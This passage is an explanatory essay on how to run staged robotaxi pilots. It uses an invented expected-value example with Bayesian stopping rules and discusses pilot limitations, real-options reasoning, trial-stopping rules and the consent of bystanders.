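| Invented example | Good machine (70%) | Bad machine (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles (human rate 0.21) | 0.105 | 0.63 | 0.2625 |
| Change over 1 billion miles, compared with human drivers | 105 fewer | 420 more | 52.5 more |
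| Crashes in a 20-million-mile pilot | About 2 | About 13 | About 5 |
| Change during the pilot, compared with human drivers | About 2 fewer | About 8 more | About 1 more |

The machine is probably safer than human drivers, but if it turns out to be more dangerous, it would do far more harm than a safer machine would prevent. Releasing it immediately would therefore add 52.5 crashes in expectation, compared with about one for a pilot.

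The company can then update its estimate. The odds that it has the bad machine start at 3 to 7. If crashes are independent, the odds after *k* crashes in the pilot are

(3/7) × 6^*k* × e^(−10.5).

Each additional crash multiplies the odds by six, because the bad machine crashes six times as often.

| Crashes in the pilot | Chance that the machine is bad |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 8% |
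| 6 | 36% |
| 7 | 77% |

The bad machine adds four times as many crashes as the good one prevents, so expanding lowers expected harm only if the chance that the machine is bad is below 20%. The company should therefore expand if there are five crashes or fewer and stop if there are six or more. A good machine would pass this test 98% of the time and a bad one 1.4% of the time.

With this rule, the company can expect about 68 fewer crashes than human drivers would have over the full billion miles, including the pilot. Never releasing the machine would prevent none. A pilot can be worthwhile even when immediate release looks beneficial. If the chance of a bad machine were only 10%, immediate release would prevent an expected 52.5 crashes, but a pilot with a suitable cut-off would prevent about 92.

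The calculation leaves out the harm from delaying deployment while the pilot runs. With a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, the pilot would take about 11 months. If the machine is good, about 10 serious-injury crashes that it would have prevented will happen for every 100 million miles of driving that the pilot postpones.

### What could make the pilot misleading?

A real machine could also be slightly worse than human drivers. If its crash rate were 10% higher than theirs, it would still pass the pilot about 68% of the time. The company would need larger stages after the pilot to detect a difference that small.

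A pilot is also unlikely to reveal a rare catastrophe. Suppose a fault causes 200 serious-injury crashes at once, but appears only once per billion miles. The fault would more than cancel the good machine's benefit, and a 20-million-mile pilot would have a 98% chance of missing it.

Some problems, such as the queue for remote help during San Francisco's blackout, appear only in a large fleet. The formula above treats each crash as independent, so it is wrong if one software error can make many cars crash on the same day.

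Software updates weaken the evidence from a pilot, just as they weaken the evidence from test miles. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, so someone has to decide which updates are large enough to require a new pilot.

New streets can have the same effect. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco that first drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier areas, and the human crash rate used as its benchmark was more than 30% above the county average. A regulator shouldn't assume that a fleet that is safer than human drivers on quiet streets will remain so when it moves to busier ones.

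Finally, a company that has built factories and promised growth to investors will find reasons to continue. It may argue that other drivers caused three of the six crashes, or that the latest software has already fixed the problem. Either claim could be true, but the pilot program no longer protects anyone if the company can make such exceptions after seeing the results.

### Why reversible steps are valuable

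Economists use real-options reasoning for investments that are uncertain and hard to undo. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. A company that builds a small factory before a large one pays to learn about demand, and it can abandon the larger project if demand is poor. The pilot similarly gives the company the option to expand if the results are good, but it is expected to cause about one serious-injury crash.

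Waiting preserves the option to expand later, but engineers may learn little from it about how often the system would fail without supervision. A delay is most useful if they spend it on better simulations, track tests or repairs. Under ETOPS, the rules for twin-engine airliners flying far from an airport, aviation regulators allowed longer routes in steps as evidence of engine reliability accumulated.

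A crash can't be undone, but a company can still stop operating if it and the city have prepared for that. The company can put a safety driver back in a car that still has a steering wheel and pedals, but not in Tesla's Cybercab, which has neither. A city can suspend a hundred robotaxis without much disruption, but this will be harder if thousands of people depend on them and the bus service has closed. Each stage of deployment should be small enough that the company and the city could stop.

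### When should a pilot stop?

Medical researchers often set rules in advance for ending a trial early. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes two writers who try to apply this idea to automated cars and reach opposite conclusions. A neurosurgeon writing in the *New York Times* noted that researchers stop trials for overwhelming benefit as well as for harm, and argued for expanding automated cars rapidly. An author of a forthcoming book replied that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries.

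Both comparisons leave something out. People die in many cancer trials, and researchers ask whether more die with the new drug than without it. Likewise, a death in a robotaxi trial doesn't by itself show that the machine is worse than human drivers. But when a medical trial stops early because the treatment is working, it normally follows a rule the researchers wrote beforehand, and the patients have often been randomly assigned to treatments. Robotaxi companies have no randomly assigned control group, and they choose where to drive.

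Before a pilot begins, the company and regulator should agree on at least these rules:

- The number of serious-injury crashes that ends the pilot, counted regardless of fault.
- The number of miles the cars must complete before the fleet can grow.
- The human benchmark, and who decides how serious each crash was.
- Single events that suspend the service at once, such as a car driving on after it has hit someone.
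- Software changes and new areas that restart the count.
- Who can enforce the rules. This should be someone who doesn't profit from expansion and who sees the data as it arrives.

In the invented example, the pilot should end at the sixth crash instead of continuing to 20 million miles. Stopping early doesn't make the test less accurate, because a machine with six crashes has already failed. A bad machine would have its sixth crash after about 9.5 million miles on average, so stopping then would prevent roughly half of its crashes in the pilot.

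More testing is needed before acting on good early results, because even the bad machine has a 28% chance of driving its first two million miles without a serious-injury crash. A company that could declare success after any good stretch would often release that machine.

### Testing on people who haven't consented

Pedestrians can't choose which cars drive past them, even if they decline to ride in a robotaxi. In *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Reed describes automated cars on public roads as an experiment that few people have agreed to join. The philosopher Patrick Lin made a similar point when he told Entrepreneur that most test versions of software affect only their users.

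In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) propose borrowing three protections from medical research. Developers should seek more robust informed consent, keep existing safeguards in place during a test, and report harm well enough for outsiders to judge whether the test should end. Uber violated the second of these in Tempe when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. Millar and Heppner also object that Tesla has tested "beta" driving software on public roads for years, with customers at the wheel who have no formal training.

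They don't ask for randomised trials of every robot, but their first principle is hard to apply on a street. A company can't get a signature from everyone who might cross the road, and one refusal would stop the whole test. Nobody consents individually to sharing the road with new human drivers either. Elected governments set the rules for those drivers, and most people who accept the risk can also learn to drive.

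Public approval is a more practical substitute for individual consent. A city could hold hearings before a pilot, require visible markings on the cars, publicly report every serious crash and make the company compensate injured bystanders without a dispute over fault. This gives people some influence over the pilot and a way to end it, although those who vote against it still face the risk.

A regulator could also protect residents of the pilot city by refusing to let a pilot begin until an independent assessor agreed that the chance of a bad machine was below 20%. At the 30% chance used in the pilot calculation, residents face about one extra serious-injury crash in expectation, while most of the later benefit may go to other cities. If the company first used simulation and track tests to bring the chance below 20%, the expected harm to residents would be no greater than from human drivers.
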